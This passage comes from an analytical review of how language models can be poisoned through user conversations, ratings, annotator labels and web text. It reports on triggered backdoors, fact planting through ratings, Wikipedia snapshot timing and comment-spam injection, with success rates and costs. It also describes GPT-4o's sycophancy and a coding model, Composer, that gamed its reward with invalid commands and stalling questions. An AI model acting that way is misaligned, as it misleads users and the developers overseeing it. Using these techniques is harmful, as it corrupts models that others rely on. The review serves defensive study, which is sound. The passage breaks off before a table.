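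Weeks and colleagues attribute this to the victim chatbots' earlier training, which was mostly clean conversation and strongly inclined them to stay polite. The structure of the training records probably contributed. If an attacker is abusive at every turn, only the first insult follows a wholly polite context. Every later one has the attacker's previous insult in its context, so most of the poisoned records teach the chatbot to answer abuse with abuse. The toxic test messages were also chosen to provoke, since they came from Reddit threads in which a toxic comment had drawn a toxic reply.

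The source of the abuse made a large difference on polite inputs. At 30%, random tweets gave an RTR of only 1.52% on DD-BART and 0.56% on BlenderBot, compared with 21.98% and 7.60% for the toxic chatbot. The researchers think abuse that fits the conversation is easier to learn. That seems reasonable, because $x$ is little help in predicting $y$ if the two are unrelated. The researchers also conclude that using either kind of chatbot works better than sampling from a dataset, but this is only partly true for GPT-J. On toxic inputs, GPT-J had the highest RTR of any source against BlenderBot (43.22%), but a lower RTR than the tweets against DD-BART (31.34% versus 38.16%).

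Weeks and colleagues used their own toxicity classifier both to choose the Reddit comments on which they trained the toxic chatbot and to measure the toxicity of the victims' replies. A victim that learned to imitate this chatbot would therefore produce the kind of abuse that the classifier recognises best, while one that learned from tweets might be abusive in ways that the classifier missed. The toxic test messages also came from the same Reddit collection. The toxic chatbot may well have been the best source, but its lead is probably smaller than reported.

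Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot's training in empathy and other good habits protected it, but its size or retraining could also explain its resistance. BlenderBot was almost three times the size of DD-BART, and its parameters changed in about 2,800 steps during retraining, compared with about 45,000 smaller steps for DD-BART. Isolating the effect of the empathetic training data would require training the same model with and without it.

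### A trigger planted over two turns

A backdoor needs a trigger in the context and abuse in the response, and a user can supply both by sending two messages. The malicious program first sent a harmless message containing the trigger word, then sent an abusive one after the chatbot replied. In the resulting record, the context $x$ contains the trigger because it includes the attacker's earlier message. In a poisoned conversation, 40% of the turns open to the attacker were abusive and another 40% carried the trigger.

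The triggers were single words, such as "manifesto" and "competent", that the researchers picked because they were rare in PersonaChat. The abuse came from either the toxic chatbot already described or a second version of it, which was trained on a smaller sample of Reddit comments and tended to repeat itself. The next table shows how often each victim replied toxically when a polite message contained the trigger.

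| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, varied abuse | BlenderBot, varied abuse | BlenderBot, repetitive abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.34% | 7.44% |
| 5% | 48.80% | 8.06% | 28.40% |
| 10% | 74.82% | 6.48% | 70.58% |
| 20% | 86.04% | 2.50% | 97.20% |
| 30% | 89.62% | 2.18% | 99.50% |

Varied abuse had almost no effect on BlenderBot, and adding more of it didn't change that. With repetitive abuse, 70.58% of its triggered replies were toxic at an injection rate of 10%, and nearly all were at 30%. This fits how fine-tuning works, since a thousand records that share a few phrases all raise the probability of the same tokens, while a thousand different insults spread their effect over many tokens. If BlenderBot's earlier training is what protected it from varied abuse, that protection did not extend to repetitive abuse.

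Repetition increases the attacker's risk of discovery. A developer who searched the training data for recurring phrases might find the attacker's messages, and would certainly find them if they all used the same insult.

At 10%, the backdoored chatbots rarely gave toxic replies to polite messages without the trigger. The share of such replies that were toxic was 1.30% for DD-BART and at most 0.56% for BlenderBot. At 30%, DD-BART's figure rose to 3.28%, high enough that ordinary users might start to complain. DD-BART's automatic scores for coherence and grammar barely changed, so a developer who checked only conversation quality would have had no reason to worry.

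Even so, chatbots were harder to backdoor than classifiers, because a chatbot has to learn a way of talking rather than one wrong label. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier work in which a backdoor in a text classifier worked more than 99% of the time at an injection rate of 10%.

Using rare words also made the attack easier to plant but less useful in private conversations. Hardly any ordinary conversations in the training data would have contained "manifesto" followed by a civil answer. Someone who wanted to target people by topic would need a word those people often use, and civil conversations containing that word would counteract the poisoned ones, though the experiments didn't test this.

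### Is one per cent enough?

In their later paper on defences, Cheruvu and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that toxic samples making up 1% of the training set are enough to inject toxicity into a chatbot, but this is true only in a narrow sense.

At an injection rate of 1%, no source of abuse produced an RTR above 0.20% on polite inputs, or one abusive reply in 500. Allowing for the toxic replies that the classifier missed would raise this to about 0.3%. A company wouldn't want even that rate, but the chatbot would rarely abuse polite users.

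On toxic inputs, DD-BART's RTR rose from 0.64% to between 9.58% and 13.78%, depending on the source of the abuse, and BlenderBot's rose from 0.58% to just under 5%. So a 1% attacker can make a chatbot more likely to join in when someone is already being abusive. That could hurt bystanders in a group chat, and it would matter a good deal on a platform where many conversations are hostile.

One per cent was not enough for a dependable backdoor either. With varied abuse, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time on DD-BART and 0.34% on BlenderBot. With repetitive abuse, it worked 7.44% of the time on BlenderBot, but the standard deviation across five trials was 11 points, so the trigger had some effect in one or two trials and almost none in the others.

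In Cheruvu and colleagues' own fine-tuning experiments, toxic samples made up 30% of one training set and 10% of the other; they did not test 1%. A better summary of the original study is that a backdoor in DD-BART became fairly reliable between 5% and 10%, and that polite users began to notice an attack without a trigger somewhere above 10%.

If the damage depends on the share of abusive conversations rather than their number, those rates would be hard for an attacker to reach. The experiments can't show which matters, because they varied the injection rate but not the size of the training set. The 7,200 abusive conversations in the 30% attack might do similar damage in a much larger set, in which case the attack would be far easier than the percentages suggest.

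### Would it work on a current chatbot?

Weeks and colleagues wanted to attack larger models but mostly couldn't. The makers of ChatGPT, GPT-3 and several other models had not released them for further training. The chatbot DialoGPT was available but produced nonsense when retrained, and the bigger versions of BlenderBot cost too much to run. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell how using simulated users affected the attacks.

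One measurement suggests that using simulated conversations might have affected the results. After retraining, BlenderBot's perplexity on those conversations was 1.79, so on average it was less uncertain about the next token than if it had been choosing between two equally likely ones. Real people are much harder to predict. A chatbot trained on their messages would have more to learn from the clean data, and it is hard to say whether that would weaken the effect of the poisoned data or make the chatbot more vulnerable to it.

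The experiments covered a single round of retraining, so they did not test how ordinary users' reactions to the poisoned chatbot would affect the next round. Users who swore back at it would themselves be writing toxic replies for the chatbot to learn from, with no attacker involved. The next update might undo some of the damage if users stayed calm or left.

The experiments also treat each conversation separately, whereas a real provider could notice a few accounts sending thousands of abusive conversations. An attacker could spread them over more accounts, but that takes money and effort, which the injection rate doesn't measure. Privacy measures may also make it harder to withdraw everything that an abusive account contributed. Anthropic, for example, removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before using the chat for training. The attack figures given so far also assume that the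 developer does not filter messages for toxicity. Filtering sharply reduces the damage from an attacker who isn't expecting it.

No one seems to have published a repetition of the conversational attack on a current model. The closest is a rerun by Cheruvu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, which used the original code, data and model (DD-BART). They ran the version of the attack in which the attacker disguises the abuse to get past filters. With no defence in place, the backdoor worked 62.18% of the time, compared with 61.56% in the original study. The attack without a trigger gave an RTR of 54.78% on toxic inputs (56.80% in the original) and 13.76% on clean inputs (18.74% in the original). So the results are repeatable, but the rerun provides no evidence about other models.

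Cheruvu and colleagues also poisoned a newer model, LLaMA-2-Chat, which has seven billion parameters and had been safety-trained by Meta. In this different attack, they inserted finished pairs of contexts and toxic responses into the fine-tuning data, as a contractor might. With 12,000 toxic pairs in a set of 40,000, the model gave toxic responses to 50.8% of toxic contexts, up from 8.8% without the attack. The two older models in the same test reached only 14.2% and 22.8%. Size and safety training evidently don't guarantee resistance, although the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat by a different method from the others, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

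All three models stayed polite in polite contexts, with an RTR of about zero, whereas DD-BART had reached 21.98% in the conversational attack at the same nominal rate of 30%. This is probably because the inserted pairs came from existing collections of toxic exchanges, in which the context was often already nasty or quite unlike the small talk in the clean data. The model could therefore learn to be toxic only in that sort of conversation. An attacker who takes part in the conversation can wait for the chatbot to say something friendly and then reply with abuse, creating a training example from which the chatbot can learn to attack a polite user.

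This can work on a current assistant only if its developer uses users' messages as training targets, which would be odd for most assistants. In small talk, both sides play the same role, so a user's message is a fair model of what the chatbot might say. But people who use ChatGPT or Claude ask for things, and a model trained to produce their messages would learn to ask for help instead of giving it. The developer of an assistant has more reason to train on the model's own answers, chosen by users' ratings, or on corrections like those of Google's reviewers. Users would then have input-only control.

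Dialog-based learning makes more sense for chatbots that people talk to for companionship. Weeks and colleagues cite Replika, a companion app with more than ten million downloads that trains on its users' conversations to personalize their experience. Even there, the danger depends on what the company updates. If one user's messages change only that user's companion, an attacker can spoil only their own conversations.

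## Can users change a chatbot for everyone with prompts and ratings alone?

When a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings instead of their messages, users have input-only control. A user who wants the chatbot to tell other people a falsehood must first get it to produce that falsehood, then give the response a thumbs up.

Several experiments on poisoned feedback assume an attacker who can do much more than submit prompts and ratings, so their success rates are a poor guide to what ordinary users can do.

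### From writing the answers to choosing between them

The strongest attacker in these experiments creates whole preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that this attacker slips the pairs into a public dataset that a developer then downloads. The attacker wants a chatbot to praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, without any trigger. A language model wrote the planted responses, and the poisoned pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another.

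The developer in this experiment used the pairs to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like a response. The chatbot wrote 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the developer fine-tuned the chatbot on the picks. After three rounds, the researchers looked at the top-ranked answer to each test prompt. They counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of these answers mentioned the subject and portrayed it as intended, and if that share had risen from round to round. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks that aimed for praise, the subject came up in at least 95% of answers. Any tester would notice if a chatbot brought up Coca-Cola in response to every question, so a real attacker would probably want a weaker effect.

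Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the planted responses into the ordinary fine-tuning data, which gave their attacker control over outputs at both stages. They estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably fail unless more than about 5% of the clean chatbot's responses already mentioned the subject in the way the attacker wanted, because a reward model can only reward what the chatbot writes. When the reward model was clean, it picked few of the planted responses in the early rounds, so the researchers suggest training the two models on data from different sources.

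*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks on 22 open-weight models. In one, the attacker used a language model to rewrite the preferred response in 3% of the preference pairs so that it mentioned a brand, a politician or a political issue, and added a trigger phrase to the prompt. With the trigger present, the planted terms became 82 percentage points more frequent on average in Qwen-1.5-14b, but less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less so in others.

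The other attacker wrote no responses, but added the trigger to the prompts in 5% of the pairs and swapped the labels so that the worse response counted as the better one. When the trigger was present, this lowered the models' helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, but their honesty scores by less than 12. Another test used the years 2024 and 2025 as triggers. The two models tested became almost as unhelpful when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, which had not appeared in the training data.

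An annotator hired to compare responses has roughly this second kind of control. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack in which a dishonest annotator writes prompts that ask for something harmful and ends each with a secret word. The model offers two responses, and the annotator marks the more harmful one as better. The annotator aims to create a backdoor that makes the chatbot answer any request containing the secret word. The answers would harm whoever the attacker used them against.

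With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (212 of them), a reward model with seven billion parameters ranked the safer response higher on 42.5% of test prompts with the secret word, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall.

The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. It stayed safe until about 5% of the comparisons (more than 2,000) were poisoned, which Rando and Tramèr consider probably impractical. An attack limited to a single harmful topic worked at 3%. The annotator's labels train only the reward model, which then rates the chatbot's answers in a second stage of training. In that stage, the chatbot must produce harmful answers on its own before the reward model can reinforce them.

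Even the 5% figure assumes that the developer reuses the annotator's prompts in the second stage and that nobody checks the labels, which both favour the attacker. But Rando and Tramèr simulated the annotator by flipping labels in an existing Anthropic dataset. A real annotator could test prompts on the model and keep those that worked best.

### An ordinary user with two buttons

The developer at least hires its annotators, but anyone can open an account and rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a study first released in 2025 and later revised, Hillel and colleagues tested whether such a user could plant a fact in a model.

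One of their planted facts was that the wag, an imaginary animal, lives in the African jungle. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between two sentences, one describing the wag and the other saying that no such species is known. The attacker clicks thumbs up if the model gives the first sentence and thumbs down if it gives the second. In a stronger version, the prompt ends with a question that other users might ask, "What is a wag?", so that training links the false sentence to the question.

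The random choice may look like an unnecessary complication, since the attacker could simply tell the model to repeat the false sentence. The reason for it lies in the loss that training with KTO tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{M_\theta(y \mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

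$M_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference copy of the model, so $r_\theta$ measures how much more probable the response is now than in that copy. The term $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the copy on that prompt. $\beta$ is a constant, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training records. The loss falls when an upvoted response becomes more probable or a downvoted one becomes less probable.

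Suppose the model gives the false sentence with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise. If $p$ is close to 0, the attacker rarely gets the false sentence to upvote. If $p$ is close to 1, as it would be if the prompt told the model to repeat the false sentence, the attacker can upvote it almost every time, but training can barely make it more probable.

The attacker gains the most per attempt when $p$ is about one half. Early in training, one thumbs-up raises the odds of the false sentence by an amount roughly proportional to $1 - p$, and the attacker can give one in a fraction $p$ of attempts. The average gain per attempt is therefore roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. One attempt when $p$ is one half is worth about 25 at either extreme. Downvoting the true sentence doubles the gain without changing the best value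 of $p$.

Hillel and colleagues give a slightly different reason, that the attacker picks prompts for which $r_\theta$ starts near zero. But if training starts from the reference copy, $r_\theta$ starts at exactly zero for every prompt, so the prompts differ instead in how far the probabilities can still move.

Models mostly followed the request to choose at random. GPT-5 gave the planted sentence 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 47%. Zephyr-7B, the model used for the main results, gave it 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around it.

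The researchers used a script, rather than clicks in a live chat, to create the training records. The script combined prompts, prepared sentences and ratings in the form that such clicks would produce. The elicitation tests make this a reasonable shortcut, though the scripted records are tidier than real ones would be.

### What the ratings changed

In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training records were poisoned, and the rest were ordinary preference data. The table shows how often the retrained model gave the planted answer, first when it had to choose between two options and then when it answered freely.

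| What the attacker planted | Fields the attacker controlled | Choice of two options | Open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animals, finished records | $x$, $y$ and $f$ | 97% | 93% |
| Imaginary animals, random choice | $x$ and $f$ | 51% | No clear effect |
| Imaginary animals, random choice plus the real question | $x$ and $f$ | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | $x$ and $f$ | 80.7% | No clear effect |
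| Insecure code | $x$ and $f$ | 53% | 60% |

The simplest version of the attack raised how often the model chose the false claim about the animals from 5% to 51%, which is a large effect. But a model picking at random between two options would score 50%, so this version may only have stopped the model from favoring the truth. The version with the real question reached 65%, which is better evidence that the attack made the model favor the false claim.

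The financial claims were false but plausible headlines, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. Before this training, the model already picked the false headline 34% of the time. After training on 100 poisoned ratings mixed with 10,000 clean ones, it picked the false headline 73% of the time. One person could give 100 ratings in an afternoon. Hillel and colleagues suggest that clean ratings do little to offset the poisoned ones because the poisoned ones all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones are mostly about other things.

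The retrained models did about as well as before on a short test of general knowledge (62.9% against 63.2% in the run with finished records).

### Where the attack stops working

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked the retrained model what a wag was, it went back to its original kind of answer. The false facts from the financial news didn't appear in its answers either, even with training sets of up to 5,000 records and up to 40% of them poisoned. They did appear in 16% of answers in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings among 10,000 records, but an ordinary user couldn't supply half of all the ratings.

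The attacker who wrote complete records needed only 200 to get the false claim into 93% of open-ended answers. This is the clearest measure so far of how much controlling outputs helps an attacker, although it comes from a single small model.

Insecure code was the exception. The researchers rewarded the model for using a setting that skips verification of a website's identity, and the retrained model used it in 60% of its answers to ordinary coding requests. The researchers think this worked because the model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make an existing habit more common. A description of the wag, by contrast, had to override the model's existing tendency to say that there was no such animal. This explanation fits Baumgärtner and colleagues' estimate that a subject has to appear in about 5% of a chatbot's responses. If the explanation is right, users who rate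 answers can reinforce a chatbot's bad habits much more easily than they can teach it new facts.

The training method also matters. With DPO instead of KTO, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% on the two-option questions, measured against the untrained model, and 5% in open-ended answers. Both figures are far below the 51% and 65% for KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable. DPO also needs two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can't directly use a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

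These results don't show what would happen to a commercial chatbot. The study trained seven-billion-parameter models directly on the ratings and used GPT-5 only to test the random-choice prompt. A provider may limit how much any one user's ratings count. It may also use ratings to train a reward model, in which case Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that poisoning the chatbot would be harder.

### When many users push the same way

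Ratings have helped change a widely used chatbot even when no one was attacking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated chatbot flattered users, went along with their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

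OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Users tend to rate agreeable answers more highly. Together with other changes in the update, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

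The checks before release also relied partly on users' reactions. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

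This is good evidence that ratings can shift a deployed model, but it can't show by how much, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment.

In a cleaner test at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart from users of the Meta AI chatbot. Users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in training, and tested each on at least a million live prompts. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the version with a small weight received 9.7% more hearts and the version with a larger weight received 28% more.

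The gain came with lower helpfulness scores, which dropped further as the weight on hearts rose. Too much weight also led the model to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give a heart when they say goodbye. Users rarely put a heart on even appropriate refusals, so the reward model learned to give refusals lower scores. Filtering the data for safety helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues left adversarial examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them. That might stop ratings from making the chatbot dangerous, but there is no obvious reason why a reward model trained to penalise harmful answers would also penalise an advertisement or a false headline.

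At both companies, large numbers of users were unintentionally pushing the model in the same direction. An attacker with a few accounts has to change the model in a way that other users aren't already changing it. Hillel and colleagues' test with 10,000 clean ratings suggests this may be possible, but those ratings were about other subjects. The result might have been different if many honest users had been asking about share prices and downvoting false answers.

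### Learning from reactions as they arrive

Developers no longer need users to click a rating button to get feedback for training. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, infers rewards from how users react to its Composer model, such as whether they keep its edits. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe collecting billions of tokens of interactions, updating the model and testing it in about five hours. In a live comparison, users kept slightly more of the updated model's edits (up 2.28%) and sent fewer dissatisfied replies (down 3.13%).

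The model also learned to cheat. The developers had been discarding attempts in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The developers caught both problems and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues discuss cheating by the model but not by users. Frequent updates would let an attacker learn within a day whether an attempt had worked and adjust it. But the attempt would also need to have a noticeable effect among an enormous amount of data, and the developers say they need large batches to see any progress even from honest reactions. No published work establishes whether the frequency of updates or the amount of data matters more.

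Another approach uses what the user says next. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the complaint, $o$, and compare its probabilities for its own earlier words with and without it:

$$A_t = \log\frac{M_\theta(y_t \mid x, o, y_{<t})}{M_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

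If the complaint cuts the probability of a token from 0.4 to 0.1, $A_t$ is about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely. If the probability doubles, $A_t$ is about +0.7, and training makes the token more likely. The user's message acts as a separate rating for every token. Training with this method on 14,000 real conversations modestly improved several models' scores for following instructions. Unrelated follow-up messages had almost no effect.

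This gives the user finer control than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the experiments, the method adjusted only tokens that were already in the response, so an attacker would still need the model to write the wanted words sometimes. But the full version of the objective trains the model towards everything it would have said after reading the user's follow-up, including words it didn't write. A user who states a falsehood in the follow-up might then be able to teach the model that falsehood directly, which comes close to output control. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test an attack, but they acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

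A single user can change a model quickly. In one experiment, after 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the retrained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. Such quick adaptation is useful in a personal assistant, but in a shared model it would let the most persistent users set the style for everyone else unless the developer kept each user's influence separate.

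Some of this work is about which user reactions should change a model at all. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) starts from the observation that a user's message may be an unreliable basis for a lasting change, or may justify one only for certain tasks.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) shows that misreading honest users can damage a model. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters practised shopping in a simulated online store and was retrained every night on the attempts that a second model judged successful from the customer's reaction. Some simulated customers thanked the assistant warmly for trying but left without buying anything. In three of five runs, the judge counted one to three of these failures as successes on the first night. After training on them, the shopping model almost stopped buying things and never recovered. It trained on so few examples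 each night that a single wrong one made up a large share of the data, which would not be true of a chatbot with millions of users.

A stricter judge, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, misclassified 1.0% of cases where customers gave up or complained politely as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of five models then did nearly as well for two weeks as one trained on the true outcomes, but they got worse over the following weeks because they had so little to learn from. This kind of judge keeps polite customers from misleading a model, but it would not stop an attacker, who can make the praise as clear as the judge requires.

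## Can text posted on the web get into training and change answers?

Some attackers publish text on the web and hope that a chatbot's developer will collect it for pretraining. They have no account with the developer and never send the chatbot a message. For the attack to work, the text has to get through the developer's filters, change what the model learns, and keep its effect through fine-tuning and preference tuning.

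There is good evidence that text posted by strangers gets into training data and that it can change the behavior of a *base model*, a model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. The evidence that it changes the chatbots people use is weaker, and some of it conflicts.

### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider would do it.

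Some image datasets are too large to distribute, so their makers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. But web domains expire, and whoever buys an expired one can serve a different picture to everyone who downloads the dataset later. In 2023, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions. In a simulation on a private copy, 1,000 altered pictures among 400 million made an image model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

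The researchers bought a few expired domains, served no pictures from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

Wikipedia is a more useful target for changing a chatbot's answers, because developers train on its text. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers work from snapshots of the site. Wikipedia took these twice a month, copying the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could predict when an article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour, and edit it just beforehand. Volunteers would still undo the edit, but the snapshot would keep it.

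Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot this way, and up to 25.3% in other languages. They based these estimates on the public edit history and changed nothing on the site. They acknowledge that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Both attacks have fairly simple remedies, because somebody maintains each of these datasets. Six image datasets now publish a digital fingerprint of every picture, so that users can discard any that have changed. However, this also discards many harmless pictures. In one older dataset, 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The rest had mostly undergone harmless changes such as resizing. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day before release and apply any corrections made in the meantime, which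 would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers catch from about 50% to 90%.

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is harder to protect. It supplies nearly all the text in several open training sets, and nobody checks its billions of pages for malicious changes.

### What 250 documents did

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each of these documents began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

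Models of every size tested learned from 250 poisoned documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, so in these experiments the number of documents mattered far more than their share of the data.

In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues planted gibberish output, which has no particular content for a model to learn. They chose it because they could measure it in a base model without fine-tuning. They did not plant an insult, an opinion or a false claim in these experiments, though people often cite the result as if it applied to any kind of manipulation.

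In a smaller pretraining experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas someone posting text on the web would have to get it included.

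### From a comment box to a training set

In a July 2026 paper, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a program to post comments on other people's websites, much as networks of fake accounts spread propaganda on social media. The attacker may want future models to repeat a claim, recommend a product, or perform worse.

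The attacker cannot see the developer's data, code or model, or choose which pages the developer collects, so the researchers estimate the probability that a planted comment ends up in a training set. They call their method HALFLIFE. For a way of planting text, $v$, and a data pipeline, $S$, it multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include} \mid v, S) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

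All three terms on the right also depend on $v$ and $S$.

A page is *injectable* if the attacker can put text on it. The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl collection for comment sections and found them on 3.4%.

A comment is *captured* if it remains after software has reduced the page to plain text. To measure this without affecting real websites, the researchers replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages with short questions and answers. The planted text survived 71.9% of the time.

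*Not filtered* means the page passes the developer's quality checks. The researchers used the filters from Dolma 3, an open training set. Simple rules about things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the pages that were left passed a quality classifier. About 5.5% of the pages therefore passed all three stages.

The overall estimate is therefore

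$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. An attacker who wants $n$ poisoned pages in the final data has to try about $n/p$ pages, where $p$ is this probability. For the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, that is 250 divided by 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

That number overstates the work involved, because about 97% of those pages have no comment section and a program can skip them. If every comment section accepted the attacker's text, the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments, since roughly one in 25 would get through the later steps.

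Other parts of the estimate favour the attacker. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 let people post without an account. If the attacker can use only those, the overall probability falls to about 0.03%, and the search grows to more than 800,000 pages. Many sites also have moderators or spam filters. The researchers posted comments only on their own test copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with settings that allowed anonymous comments. They also sampled pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so the estimate leaves out the chance that no crawler visits a page after the comment is posted.

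The target of 250 comments may also be too low. The documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. Graf and colleagues show that as many comments as gibberish documents can get into a training set, but they don't show that the comments would have the same effect.

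They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3. An attacker could reach that share only by commenting on every page in the crawl that allows comments.

### What the filters look at

Testing a comment on Dolma 3's public filters before posting it is of little use. When GPT-4.1 rewrote comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, their survival rate did not rise significantly.

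The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment passes probably depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, not much less often than pages with their original comments (7.2%). An attacker would presumably gain more from choosing pages carefully than from polishing the comment. Developers could defend against this by removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the article.

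Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages with different kinds of poison. Gibberish survived rewriting in only 1.2% of documents, but claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase of an opinion still contains the opinion. Rewriting therefore protects fairly well against the attack that needed only 250 documents, but much less well against ordinary-looking falsehoods.

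### Why advertisements fail

Advertising fails as a way to get text into training, though it looks easier than commenting because an attacker can pay to appear on thousands of websites at once without asking their owners. It fails because a page usually arrives with an empty slot, and a script in the reader's browser then runs an auction and fetches the winning advertisement.

Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it and doesn't run scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive. Almost 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

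Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser. Most ad slots now filled, but about three-quarters of them displayed the ad in a separate frame, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the text of the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was either topic suggestions generated by Google or stray code, and none came from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles and other material that website owners place themselves, which might well reach a crawler like any other text.

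The same technical detail has hindered at least one propaganda campaign. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl for pages from Glassbridge, a network of websites that circulates Chinese state media. Common Crawl had archived many of them, but the sites load their articles with scripts, and the archived pages that the lab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same network did not depend on scripts, and some did get into a model.

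### From the base model to the chatbot

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments affect a model by pretraining small models on web text that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with biased answers, repeated 40 of them many times in the training data, and kept the other 20 for testing.

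The test compared two versions of the same answer, one favouring the planted company and one with the names swapped, and recorded which version the model assigned a higher probability. Clean models assigned a higher probability to the version favouring the planted company slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that share, before and after fine-tuning on clean conversations.

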